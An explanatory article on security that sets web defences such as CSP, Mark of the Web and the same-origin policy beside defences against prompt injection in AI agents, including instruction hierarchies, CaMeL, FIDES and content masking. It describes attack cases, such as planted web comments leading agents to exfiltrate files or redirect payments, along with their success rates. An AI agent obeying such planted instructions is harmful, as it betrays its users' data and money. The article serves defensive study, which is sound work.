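CERT/CC advised developers to decide which characters they would accept, because a filter that removes dangerous characters can miss some. MySpace, a social network with 32 million members in 2005, instead let members decorate their profiles with HTML and filtered out anything on a list of forbidden items. In October of that year, a 19-year-old who called himself Samy got a script past the filter, partly by splitting a forbidden word over two lines, which some browsers still read as one word.

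According to Grossman's *Cross-Site Scripting Worms & Viruses* (2007), when a logged-in member opened Samy's profile, the script ran in the member's browser and sent background requests to MySpace. These added Samy to the member's friends, inserted a line calling him the member's hero, and copied the script into the member's profile, where the next visitor would pick it up. Overnight it altered more than a million profiles, and MySpace shut down the site to clean up. Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* (2005) reported little damage, but the technique could also have stolen or destroyed data.

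Grossman compared Samy with Code Red, a worm that infected 359,000 computers in under 24 hours in 2001. His company sold website security, and an altered profile is a much smaller problem than an infected computer, but his explanation for Samy's speed is convincing. Code Red tried internet addresses at random and wasted most of its attempts, while Samy reached a working, logged-in browser every time someone visited an infected profile.

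MySpace's filter failed because browsers ran code that the filter did not recognize as a script. If MySpace had escaped the HTML in profiles, the worm could not have run, but members would have lost their decorations.

### Content Security Policy and Trusted Types

Developers kept missing places that needed escaping, so browser makers added Content Security Policy as a second defence. In the original design, a site sent each page with a policy containing an allowlist of hosts. The soup site might allow scripts only from its own server and one analytics company, and the browser would then ignore a script posted in a comment.

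In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) tested how well this worked by extracting 26,011 different policies from Google's index of about 106 billion pages. They could automatically bypass 94.72% of them. The figure was almost the same, 94.68%, for the 22,425 policies that restricted scripts rather than only recording violations or serving another purpose. Most of these contained the keyword "unsafe-inline", which permits scripts written directly into the page. Site owners often needed it because their own pages had many such scripts, but it also allows an attacker's scripts to run.

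They then took the 2,437 policies without obvious holes of this kind and could still bypass 51.05% of them, usually through a host on the allowlist. Some approved hosts returned data wrapped in a function call and let the requester name the function, so an attacker could load the response as a script and choose which function it called. Others stored a copy of AngularJS, a popular library that evaluates expressions it finds in a page's text, so an attacker could load the library and add an expression to the page. Neither was a flaw until another site's policy trusted the host, and the host's owner might never learn that it had. A typical policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length. Roth, Barron and colleagues studied archived policies from 10,000 highly ranked domains and found that some allowlists contained expired or misspelt domain names, which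 gave attackers another way in.

Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended replacing the list with a nonce, a random code that the server generates anew for each page. The server writes the code into the policy and into each of its own script tags, and the browser runs only the scripts that carry it. An attacker's comment cannot contain the right code, because the server had not yet chosen it when the attacker wrote the comment. The keyword "strict-dynamic" lets a script with the nonce load further scripts, so that large sites do not have to rewrite everything. Google's browser project, Chromium, now tracks policies on this basis, and its *Web Mitigation Metrics* describes lists of hosts as mostly ineffective.

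Nonces do not help when one of the site's own scripts takes text, perhaps from the page's address, and writes it into the page as markup. Trusted Types, a later addition, makes the browser reject plain text at the points where a script can do this. The script must first pass the text through a function that the site's developers have set up. Reviewers can then check a few functions instead of every line that touches the page.

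Adoption of Content Security Policy has been slow. The *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's regular web survey found a policy on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% in the 2024 edition. Of the policies that dealt with scripts, about 92% still had "unsafe-inline" and only around 20% used nonces. The 92% figure slightly overstates the problem, because browsers ignore "unsafe-inline" when a nonce is present. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* counted 170,057 policies among 819,002 leading sites on 13 June 2026. Of these, 46.8% had "unsafe-inline", 24.7% used nonces and 0.2% required Trusted Types. Its figure for "unsafe-inline" is probably lower because it counts every policy, including the many that have nothing to do with scripts.

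Report URI sells tools for managing these policies, but its explanation for the weak ones is plausible. To remove "unsafe-inline", a site owner has to know every script on every page, and a wrong guess breaks the site. Companies that did this work seem to have benefited. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* shows cross-site scripting falling from 30% of Google's payments for reported flaws in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023. Google's move to strict policies is one likely cause, though the share would also fall if payments for other kinds of flaw grew.

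### Why these defences miss a sentence

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, tested agents against this kind of website. They built a travel site that accepted comments and images, planted instructions there as any visitor could, and gave four agents ordinary tasks such as summarising the page. Do Browser, an extension running in the user's own browser, joined a video meeting with the camera and microphone on. Browser Use, which runs on the user's machine, opened a local system file and sent its contents to another site.

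The attacks on Browser Use succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials, with 20 trials for each combination of instruction and model. The researchers presented the instructions as help with the user's task and reworded some for particular models, so these rates are for a well-prepared attacker. The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. OpenAI's Operator, whose model was trained against such attacks, was harder to steer into serious actions, but it raised fewer warnings when the planted text was worded as a recommendation rather than an order.

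Shapira and colleagues explain why each browser defence failed to react. The comment has no suspicious syntax for a script filter to remove. It doesn't violate Content Security Policy, because nobody has injected a script and the agent's own code does the clicking. The agent also moves between websites with the user's permission, which a script cannot do.

Suppose a comment on the soup site asks any assistant that summarises the page to recommend a certain brand of stock cube. Escaping leaves the comment unchanged because it contains none of the five special characters. Even if it did contain one, escaping would only make the browser display the comment as text, which a language model would still read. Stripping out hidden elements and HTML comments before the agent reads the page can still help a little, because many of the planted instructions on the public web are in those parts.

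Escaping works on the web because the browser runs code while a person reads the text, so a developer can stop the browser from treating text as code without changing what the person reads. An agent's model both reads the text and acts on it. It must understand a sentence to summarise it, and that understanding is enough for it to follow any instruction the sentence contains.

### Marking the untrusted text

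The closest equivalent to escaping is to put untrusted text between markers and tell the model not to obey anything inside them. An attacker who knows the marker can write the closing one and continue as if they were the operator, much as a visitor to an old website could type a closing quotation mark and add code after it. The developer can prevent this by choosing a random marker for every request, as websites do with nonces for scripts. But the model is only told what the marker means and may still obey the text inside, whereas a browser will not run a script without the right nonce.

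In March 2024 Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested several ways of marking untrusted text, which they called "spotlighting". Delimiting puts markers at the start and end of the text. Datamarking replaces the spaces between words with an unusual character, so "I love this soup" becomes `I^love^this^soup` and the marking runs through the whole text. Encoding turns the text into strings of letters and digits, for example in Base64, and asks the model to decode it before use. The better methods cut the success rate of attacks on GPT models from over 50% to under 2%, with little loss of quality on the task. Encoding suited only the most capable models because weaker ones made decoding mistakes.

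David C recommends Microsoft's marking methods, among other measures, and says even ordinary XML tags around outside text can help. He is more wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, whereas the MySpace filter had to handle a few odd spellings of one word.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can also train the model to prioritize text by its source. In April 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy" that ranks the operator's system message highest, then the user's messages, and tool outputs, such as a web page the agent has opened, lowest.

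"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) describes training examples in which instructions from sources with different levels of authority either agree or conflict. If a user asks for an answer in Spanish and the operator has not ruled it out, the model learns to comply. If a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's mail, the model learns to answer as if the instruction were not there. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was considerably harder to mislead, even with some kinds of attack that were not in the training data, but it also began to refuse some harmless requests.

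The researchers treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as one to ignore. That rule is too simple when a user tells an agent to "install this program by following its README file", because the user wants the agent to follow the file's installation steps but not, say, an instruction to upload the user's passwords. This problem doesn't arise with a customer's name in a database, which should never run as a command. For an agent, what counts as data depends on the user's request, so a label on the text isn't enough to determine which instructions to follow.

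### Separate channels for instructions and data

StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2024, came closer to the parameterised query. The software around the model takes the developer's instruction and the outside data as separate inputs and marks them off with reserved tokens. It deletes any copy of those tokens from the data, so the data cannot contain a fake boundary. The researchers then trained the model on examples where the data section contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it.

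SecAlign, a follow-up by Chen and colleagues, instead trains the model on two answers to each example, one that does the intended task and one that obeys the planted instruction. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. SecAlign reported attack success rates below 10%, even for attacks much more sophisticated than those in training. In 2025 Meta released open models trained in a similar way, with a separate message role for untrusted input.

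StruQ deletes reserved tokens from the data with ordinary code, so a developer can be certain that none remain. It also trains the model to ignore instructions in the data, but that training can fail. Researchers have since beaten most of the published defences they tried, including trained models, by tailoring attacks to each one.

### Labels inside the network

In 2024, Egor Zverev and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well models separate instructions from data. They put the same short instruction in the part of the prompt meant for commands and in the part meant for data, and checked whether the model behaved differently. None of the models they tested separated the two well, and the usual remedies either helped little or made the models less useful.

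In 2025 Zverev and colleagues proposed a change to the network called ASIDE. A language model first converts each token into a long list of numbers. Normally the word "delete" produces the same list whether it comes from the operator or from a web page. ASIDE takes the numbers for data tokens in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The word then enters the network in a different form when it comes from a web page. After ordinary training without any examples of attacks, models with this change were better at separating instructions from data and at resisting prompt injection.

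The rotation resembles the no-execute mark on computer memory because it is attached to the data, and an attacker cannot remove it by writing different text. A processor always enforces the no-execute mark, but the later layers of the network learn to act on the rotation during training, and how reliably they do so varies.

### Whether prompt injection is like SQL injection

David C calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because the comparison leads developers to expect a fix as complete as the parameterised query. He thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully prevented. He would rather developers call the model an "inherently confusable" deputy and design for the times when someone confuses it. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may be a poor use of a language model.

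The web's history shows that a known defense can take a long time to reach working systems. Escaping was available in 2000, but the Samy worm still spread through MySpace in 2005, and most script policies in 2016 gave no protection. SQL injection followed a similar course. David C dates its peak to around 2010 and attributes the better defaults that came afterwards to a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection. Web developers could permanently fix a vulnerable page once they found it, but agent developers have no equivalent repair.

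The possibility of failure alone cannot be what sets language models apart, because engineers already rely on defences that depend on chance. He cites one of them, the Memory Tagging Extension in ARM processors, as a defence that enforces separation. The processor compares a small tag on a pointer, which holds a memory address, with a tag on the memory it points to, and stops the program if they differ. There are only sixteen possible tags, so a bad pointer will sometimes match by luck. A nonce, too, is safe only because nobody is likely to guess it.

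An attacker cannot improve the odds of guessing a random memory tag, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program, which somebody may notice. With a language model, however, the odds depend on the wording of the attack. An attacker can buy the same product, try thousands of wordings in private, and send only one that worked. An average success rate of 2% over a researcher's test set is therefore a poor estimate of that message's chance of success.

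David C's claim is about current models, and a design like ASIDE might eventually weaken it. But even a network that tracked sources perfectly would have to decide which steps in the README the user wanted it to follow.

### What a lower success rate is worth

Marking and training are still useful. Most instructions that researchers have found on public web pages are crude, and a model that ignores crude instructions avoids many problems with almost no inconvenience to its user. A lower attack success rate also forces an attacker to make more attempts, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

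The benefit shrinks when attackers can easily make many attempts. If each of 100 emails had an independent 2% chance of steering an agent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An agent that reads a public mailbox may face many more than 100. The owner may accept this risk if the agent can only summarise, since the result might be a misleading paragraph, but should plan as though one of the emails will succeed if the agent can make payments.

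The older defences still apply to what the agent writes. If a support agent's reply appears on a web page, the page should escape it as it would a visitor's comment, because a planted instruction may have led the model to include a script. If the agent looks up orders in a database, its search terms should be passed as parameters. In both cases an ordinary parser handles the model's output, so these defences guarantee that the output is treated as data, whatever the model has written.

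## Recording where content came from

The software around a model needs a reliable record of sources to refuse an action because of who wrote the text that led to it. Windows has kept a similar record for about twenty years by labeling files downloaded from the internet. Programs that check for the label treat those files with more caution. Attackers have found many ways to remove the label, and an agent's record of its sources can fail in most of the same ways.

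### What Windows writes beside a file

When someone saves an email attachment called `invoice.docx`, the mail program tells Windows where the file came from, and Windows writes a note beside it. NTFS, the file system on most Windows disks, lets a file have extra streams of data under the same name. The note goes into a hidden stream called Zone.Identifier, and Microsoft's specification gives its basic form as two lines of text:

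```
[ZoneTransfer]
ZoneId=3
```

This note is the Mark of the Web. The number stands for a security zone: 0 is the user's own computer, 1 the local network, 2 sites on a trusted list, 3 the internet and 4 restricted sites. Since Windows 10, the note has also included the address of the file and of the page that linked to it. Microsoft had left addresses out for years because they can contain secrets. Eric Lawrence recounts on text/plain (2016) that an older mark, inside saved web pages, included the full address, and that attackers searched Google for these marks to collect user names and passwords.

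The mark has no effect until another program checks for it. If the user double-clicks a marked program, Windows checks its reputation with Microsoft's SmartScreen service, has any antivirus software scan it, checks its digital signature and asks the user to confirm. Word opens a marked document in Protected View, a restricted mode for reading. Since 2022 Office has blocked macros in files from zone 3 but not zone 2, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. But Windows skips the usual checks and prompts if someone starts a marked program from a command prompt.

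### How files lose the mark

Some programs leave files unmarked. For a few years, Firefox marked downloads that the user saved but not those the user opened straight away. When Lawrence tested Outlook 2010 for the blog text/plain, it marked attachments that he saved but not ones that he dragged to a folder. The curl tool that comes with Windows downloads files without marking them. A marked file also loses its mark when someone copies it to a USB stick that uses FAT32, an older file system that cannot store the mark.

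Archives cause more trouble because unpacking creates new files. A downloaded ZIP file has the mark, but the program that unpacks it must copy the mark to every file it extracts. In 2016 Lawrence found that Windows Explorer, WinRAR and WinZip did this, while IZArc did not and 7-Zip did so only in some cases. 7-Zip 22.0 can copy the mark, but only if the user turns the feature on, according to DShield's *7-Zip & MoW*.

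A disk image, such as an .iso file, is a copy of a whole disc that Windows can open as if it were a drive. The files inside cannot have their own marks, and for years Windows ignored the mark on the image, so a document opened from a downloaded image looked like a local file. Vumetric's *Microsoft fixes MoTW zero-day used to drop malware via ISO files* (2022) reports that Microsoft fixed this in November 2022. Windows now treats the files as having the image's mark.

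The weakness had existed for years, but it became more useful to attackers in 2022, when Microsoft began to block macros in marked files. The security company Sophos saw attackers using archives and disk images and thought the macro change was probably the cause.

Other flaws let attackers avoid the mark even in formats that Windows handled itself. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, described two that Microsoft also fixed in November 2022. In one, a user who ran a file directly from a ZIP archive got no warning, although the same file would have triggered one after extraction. In the other, the attacker made the file read-only before putting it in the archive, so Windows could not write the mark when it extracted the file and later ran it without a warning. Attackers were already using one of these flaws when Microsoft fixed them.

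Programs can also read the mark wrongly. Windows has a function that works out a file's zone from both its mark and its location, because a file on a stranger's network share is suspicious even without a mark. The component that opens internet shortcuts checked only for the Zone.Identifier stream instead of using this function. An attacker could therefore put an unmarked shortcut on a network share, and Windows would skip an important security prompt. Microsoft fixed this in February 2024, according to Lawrence's advice to developers, *Mark-of-the-Web* (text/plain, 2022, since updated).

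Microsoft deliberately allows some files to go without the mark. Users can clear it with an "Unblock" box in the file's properties. Files that OneDrive synchronises to a computer don't get the mark, and neither do files that a user opens in Word or Excel from a SharePoint site. Microsoft warns administrators that anyone who has permission to add files to a SharePoint site can add files that contain macros.

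A label like this protects the user only if every program that copies or unpacks the file passes the label on, and every program that opens the file checks it correctly. Windows treats unlabeled files as local, so a dangerous file looked safe whenever a program dropped the label. Microsoft had little choice, because users already had disks full of unlabeled files that they needed to open. Someone who builds an agent today can choose the opposite default and treat text of unknown origin as untrusted.

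### One page with several authors

Keeping the record is harder for an agent that browses the web, because a single page can contain text from many parties. A shop's page might include the shop's checkout button, a customer's review and an advertisement that another company's script inserted. A browser stores these as separate elements and enforces rules about what each can do, such as letting a link, but not a paragraph, open another page.

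*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) mainly criticizes agents for discarding all of this. Their software gives the model a screenshot of the page or one long text made from its markup, and in either form the advertisement and the checkout button are just neighbouring words. A paragraph still cannot send a request itself, but the model may send one after reading it.

Keeping the browser's own record would not be enough. If an advertiser's script writes a button directly into the shop's page, the browser treats the button as the shop's. To see how often this happens, Iqbal loaded 1,270 popular web pages in September 2026 with added code that recorded which script created or changed each element. The browser attributed 10% of the elements on an average page to outside parties, while Iqbal's code attributed 22.7% to them. On 86% of pages, the browser wrongly credited at least one element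 to the site. It missed most of the outside elements that accept typed text or submit forms.

These figures probably overstate the number of outside parties involved. Iqbal identifies parties by domain name, so scripts that a company serves from a second domain it owns count as an outsider's. An element also counts as an outsider's if an outside script changed it but did not create it. Still, the two records differ enough that an agent should not rely on the browser's record alone.

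### One model that plans and one that reads

Even a perfect record of sources doesn't help if one model reads everything and also decides what to do. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. The privileged model plans how to carry out the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes things between them.

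Suppose the user requests a summary of their latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email, which the controller stores under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model has the controller show `$VAR2` to the user. The privileged model never reads the email or the summary, so an instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary but cannot make the agent delete the user's mail.

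The quarantined model may return an answer directly to the privileged model only if the question has a fixed set of answers, such as "invoice", "complaint" or "other". The controller can then check that the answer is one of these before passing it on.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. A hijacked summary might also persuade the user to copy private data into a hostile website.

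Willison discussed another gap in 2025, when Google DeepMind published a successor called CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. Suppose the user writes, "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting." The quarantined model has to find Bob's address and the document's name in the meeting notes. If someone has planted text in the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead. This changes a value that the plan uses but not the plan itself, so the privileged model will send the document to the attacker without having seen anything suspicious.

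CaMeL closes this gap by tracking values. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, written as ordinary code, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before a tool call such as sending the document, the interpreter checks these records against the operator's rules. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter can stop and prompt the user to confirm it, even if neither model detected a problem.

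### Label arithmetic

For these checks to work, the software has to label any value that a program or model makes from other values. Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, has rules for this. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies them to agents in FIDES, a system built at Microsoft.

Each value has two labels. The first is either trusted or untrusted. The second is the set of people who may read the value. When software combines two values, the result is trusted only if both parts were trusted, and its permitted readers are those who could read both parts, which is the intersection of the two sets. For example:

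`(trusted, {Ana, Ben}) + (untrusted, {Ana, Cara}) = (untrusted, {Ana})`

Mixing data can therefore only lower trust and shrink the audience. Nobody can say for certain which parts of a model's input influenced its answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything the model read. It does the same for the result of a tool call and for anything the tool stores. An archive program skips this step when it unpacks a file without copying the mark. An agent makes the same mistake when it saves a summary of a web page to its memory without a label, because it will later read the summary as its own note.

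FIDES then applies two rules before a tool call. If the call has real consequences, such as moving money, the decision to make it and the values it uses must be trusted. If the call sends data somewhere, every recipient must be a permitted reader. The operator can apply either rule or both to a given tool. The second rule still helps if an attacker has taken over the model, because the data cannot go to anyone who isn't a permitted reader.

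These labels don't cover information that leaks through an agent's choice of actions. If an agent books a meeting room only when a confidential file mentions a merger, anyone who can see the booking learns something about the file, even though the agent sent none of its text. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because stopping it would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent had read a secret.

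### Paying an invoice

A full example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Ana keeps a company's accounts and tells her agent to pay the invoice that Harrow Print, a supplier, emailed this week. The agent can read her mail, look up suppliers in the company's records, send email and make payments. Her colleague Ben also has access to the records.

| Value | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
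| Ana's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Harrow's email with the invoice | Untrusted | Ana, Harrow, the bank |
| Harrow's entry in the company's records | Trusted | Ana, Ben, the bank |
| Anything made from the email and the entry | Untrusted | Ana, the bank |

Someone had to choose these labels. An email's readers are normally its sender and recipients, so the operator has added the bank as a reader, because it needs to know the amount in order to pay.

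Suppose first that one model does everything. Once it reads the invoice, all its later output is untrusted, so the first rule blocks the payment whether or not the invoice is genuine. An attacker gets nothing, but Ana has to pay the bill herself.

The agent can get further with two models. The planning model is told that an email from Harrow exists, but the email's text stays in a variable. The planning model has the quarantined model extract the amount due as a number, which is stored in a second variable that the planning model can pass on without reading. It takes Harrow's account number from the company's records, because Ana's request named Harrow, and has the software pay the amount into that account. The decision to pay and the account number are trusted, but the amount is not.

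Under the strict form of the first rule, the software still refuses. The operator can relax the rule for this tool, for instance by having the software accept an untrusted amount if it matches the company's purchase order and ask Ana otherwise. An instruction hidden in the invoice can no longer redirect the money. It may cause the quarantined model to misreport the amount, but a wrong amount will not match the order, so the software will ask Ana.

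The second rule protects the company's records. Suppose Ana also asks for a polite reply to Harrow, and the quarantined model drafts it from the email and the records. A hidden instruction might make the model include details that Harrow should not see. The draft's permitted readers are Ana and the bank, so the software will not send it to Harrow.

Two cases still need a person. In the first, the invoice lists a new bank account for Harrow. That account number is untrusted, so the agent cannot use it. A careful clerk would phone the supplier, because a changed account number is a common trick in invoice fraud. In the second, Ana makes a vaguer request, such as "pay the invoice that came this morning". The supplier's name would then come from the email, and because the agent would use that untrusted name to look up the account number, the number would be untrusted too.

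### Hiding parts of a page

An email arrives as separate fields, such as sender, subject and body, so it is easy to hide only the body from an agent. An agent on a website must see the page to know where to click, but the page mixes the site's buttons with other people's text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces each untrusted part with a placeholder before the agent sees the page. Each placeholder has a short description, such as "user comment" or "review", and the agent can still see the layout and use the site's own menus.

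If the task depends on a hidden part, the agent sends a question about it to a quarantined model and specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from a list. The question might be whether a review is positive. An instruction to visit another website cannot fit any of these types, so it never reaches the agent.

A false answer can still fit the required format. If the agent is looking for the one bug report marked critical, an attacker can write a report that makes the quarantined model answer yes, and the agent will act on the wrong report. Nikolić and colleagues call this selection hijacking and leave it to other safeguards, such as asking the user before sensitive actions. They limit a related attack on averages taken over reviews by asking the quarantined model about each review separately, so that an instruction planted in one review cannot change how the model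 reads the others.

The protection depends on someone labelling the untrusted parts correctly. Nikolić and colleagues would like each site's owner to do it. They labelled three sites by hand (GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit) and found that 15 to 30 short rules were enough for each. For sites that don't provide labels, they had a language model infer them from the page's structure, with all text removed so that planted instructions could not influence the model. The model missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab.

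Small gaps in labelling may matter a lot. Iqbal notes that in the masking researchers' own tests, one mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a defence that relied only on the prompt. Iqbal also doubts that owners can label everything, because advertisers' scripts add elements while the page is open and the owner doesn't always know which ones.

Iqbal's own system, INTACT, uses the record of which script created or changed each element, and does not need owners to label anything. It shows the model only one element at a time while the model decides what to do. If the user wants to search a shop for paper towels, the model sees the search box and decides to type in it. It then sees the button, with a short log that records the previous step as typing in the same form and leaves out the text of other elements. The surrounding software carries out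 a step only if that kind of element allows it, so it will not click on a plain paragraph, whatever text it contains. The software also asks the user before acting on anything that an outside party created or changed.

INTACT treats everything the site's own server delivers as trusted, including visitors' comments on a forum. Its record would not show that a hostile comment came from an outsider, although the comment could not influence decisions about other elements. Masking handles comments better and advertisers' scripts worse, because a site's owner knows which boxes hold comments but may not know what a script will add. An agent could use both records.

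### How many tasks the agents still complete

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace, along with planted instructions that try to make the agent do something else. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 of the attacks worked on an ordinary agent without checks. None worked on FIDES or on an ordinary agent with labels once the software enforced the rules. Without the rules, 21 attacks worked on FIDES, because the planning model could still open a variable and read the text inside.

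The result of zero successful attacks is partly due to the labelling. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. An operator would have to guess these places. Costa and colleagues also did not count a few attacks that the benchmark had scored as successes, such as harmless Slack messages that the rules allowed.

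The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column is the unweighted average of the other four.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| Agent that can pass on variables but not read them, rules enforced | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 | 45.9 |
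| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The rules cut the ordinary agent's score by half, and FIDES recovered only a small part of the loss. In banking it did slightly worse than the simpler agent that could never look inside a variable. Many of the banking tasks, like Ana's, require the agent to read a file and do what it says. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, and the rules then block the payment as intended. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o sometimes confused the names of variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they still could not complete tasks that the rules forbid.

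CaMeL's loss was smaller. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that agents completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with it and 84% without it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that FIDES and CaMeL are both versions of the two-model pattern. But the two teams used different models and rules, so the gap between their scores doesn't show which design is better.

Untrusted content masking barely reduced the number of tasks completed in a test of 100 tasks on ten websites that its researchers built. The test used three recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The price per task rose by between 5% and 84%, mostly because of the extra questions to the quarantined model. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the pages had less clutter. No attacks succeeded in a separate test. These results look much better than those for FIDES,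 but half of the tasks needed no untrusted text, and masking does not restrict the agent's actions.

The INTACT evaluation used attacks on 1,091 real web pages. An ordinary planner let 73.1% of the attacks through. INTACT's planner let 12.8% through, and each of those would at most have led to a request for the user's consent. Showing the model one element at a time disrupted 3.7% of tasks and slowed the agent. All the tasks ended in an action on the page, such as a search or a click, so these figures don't cover requests to summarise a page.

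Some requests cannot be answered without the untrusted text. When Nikolić and colleagues tried masking on GitLab, a site where programmers share code, the agent could not answer questions such as which feature a bug report was requesting, because the answer could not be reduced to a yes, a number or a date. They then let the quarantined model return a sentence if the user approved it first. The agent completed as many tasks as it had without masking, but protection on the tasks that need a sentence depends on the user noticing any instruction planted in it.

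## Keeping websites apart when one agent reads them all

Browsers keep track of each page's origin (the scheme, host name and port in its address), and since the 1990s the same-origin policy has stopped scripts from one origin reading the content of another. People can therefore visit a stranger's website while logged in to their bank in another tab, and the site's scripts cannot read the bank's pages. The policy does not stop an agent that works in both tabs from carrying text between them.

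### What counts as the same origin

Suppose a script is running on a page at `https://www.example.com/recipes/leek`. The table shows which other addresses the browser treats as the same origin.

| Address | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `https://www.example.com/account` | Yes | Only the path differs |
| `https://www.example.com:443/recipes/onion` | Yes | 443 is the usual port for https |
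| `http://www.example.com/recipes/leek` | No | Different scheme, and so a different port |
| `https://example.com/recipes/leek` | No | Different host name |
| `https://shop.example.com/` | No | Different host name |
| `https://www.example.com:8443/recipes/leek` | No | Different port |

The path does not count, so two members' profiles on a social network have the same origin even though different people wrote them.

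The policy broadly lets one origin send information to another but not read what comes back, as W3C's *Same Origin Policy* explains. A page can link to another site, submit a form to it, show an image from it, or display one of its pages in a frame, which is a window inside the page. But a script on the outer page cannot read the text in the frame or, as web.dev's *Same origin policy* notes, the image's data. The designers could not ban sending as well, because following a link sends a request and the web depends on links between sites.

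Attackers exploited the permission to send requests to other sites. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the visitor's browser submit a form to a site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the login cookie, so the request looks genuine, and the site may change a delivery address or move money. Site owners had to close this gap themselves, usually by putting a secret code in each form. The hostile page can't copy the code because the same-origin policy stops it from reading the form.

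The same-origin policy has never restricted the browser's user. A user can copy an account number from a bank's page and paste it into a tax form on another site. This moves private data between origins, and the browser allows it because the user chose to do it.

### A process for each site

The browser's code enforces the same-origin policy, and that code has bugs. Chrome displays pages in renderer processes, which are running programs whose memory the operating system keeps separate from that of other programs. Until 2018, Chrome often put pages from different websites in the same renderer process, so an attacker whose page exploited a memory bug could take over that process and read whatever else was in it.

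Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, described how Google gave each website its own process. They had two reasons to think that websites could no longer safely share one. Websites now held a lot of private data, so a hijacked renderer process was worth more to an attacker. Spectre, a processor flaw made public in January 2018, also let a script read the memory of its own process without any bug in the browser. In a talk with the same title, Oskov (2019) described the remedy as keeping data worth stealing out of the attacker's process.

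Chrome 67 turned on Site Isolation for all sites on desktop computers, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation*. At first it protected against Spectre and similar attacks. Stopping an attacker who controls a whole renderer was harder. A hijacked renderer can misreport which site it is working for, so the browser's main process has to check every request for a site's data. Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) announced this protection for desktops with Chrome 77, along with isolation on Android for sites where users enter passwords.

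The extra processes increased memory use by about 10% to 13% in practice, according to a Google statement that Chrome Unboxed reported. Google also separated pages by site, which is a broader category than origin. `www.example.com` and `shop.example.com` are different origins but belong to one site, so they may still share a process.

### How an agent carries data across

Suppose a user asks an agent to check a flight booking in their webmail and then answer a question on a travel forum. The agent reads the email and then opens the forum, where another visitor has written that replies must include the traveller's booking reference and phone number. The model drafts a reply with both, and the software types it into the reply box.

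When an agent reads a phone number in a user's webmail and types it into a forum, the browser has no request to refuse, because no script on the forum has read the webmail page. The two pages are still in separate processes, but the agent has carried text from one to the other. In the browser, the agent's typing looks much like a user copying and pasting, except that the user never decided to share the phone number.

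In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. They built simple web pages on separate domains and asked each agent what it could see and do. They tested OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages.

| Agent | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types text when the user asks |
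|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through its memory of the chat | After the user agrees to Agent Mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in auto browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
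| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

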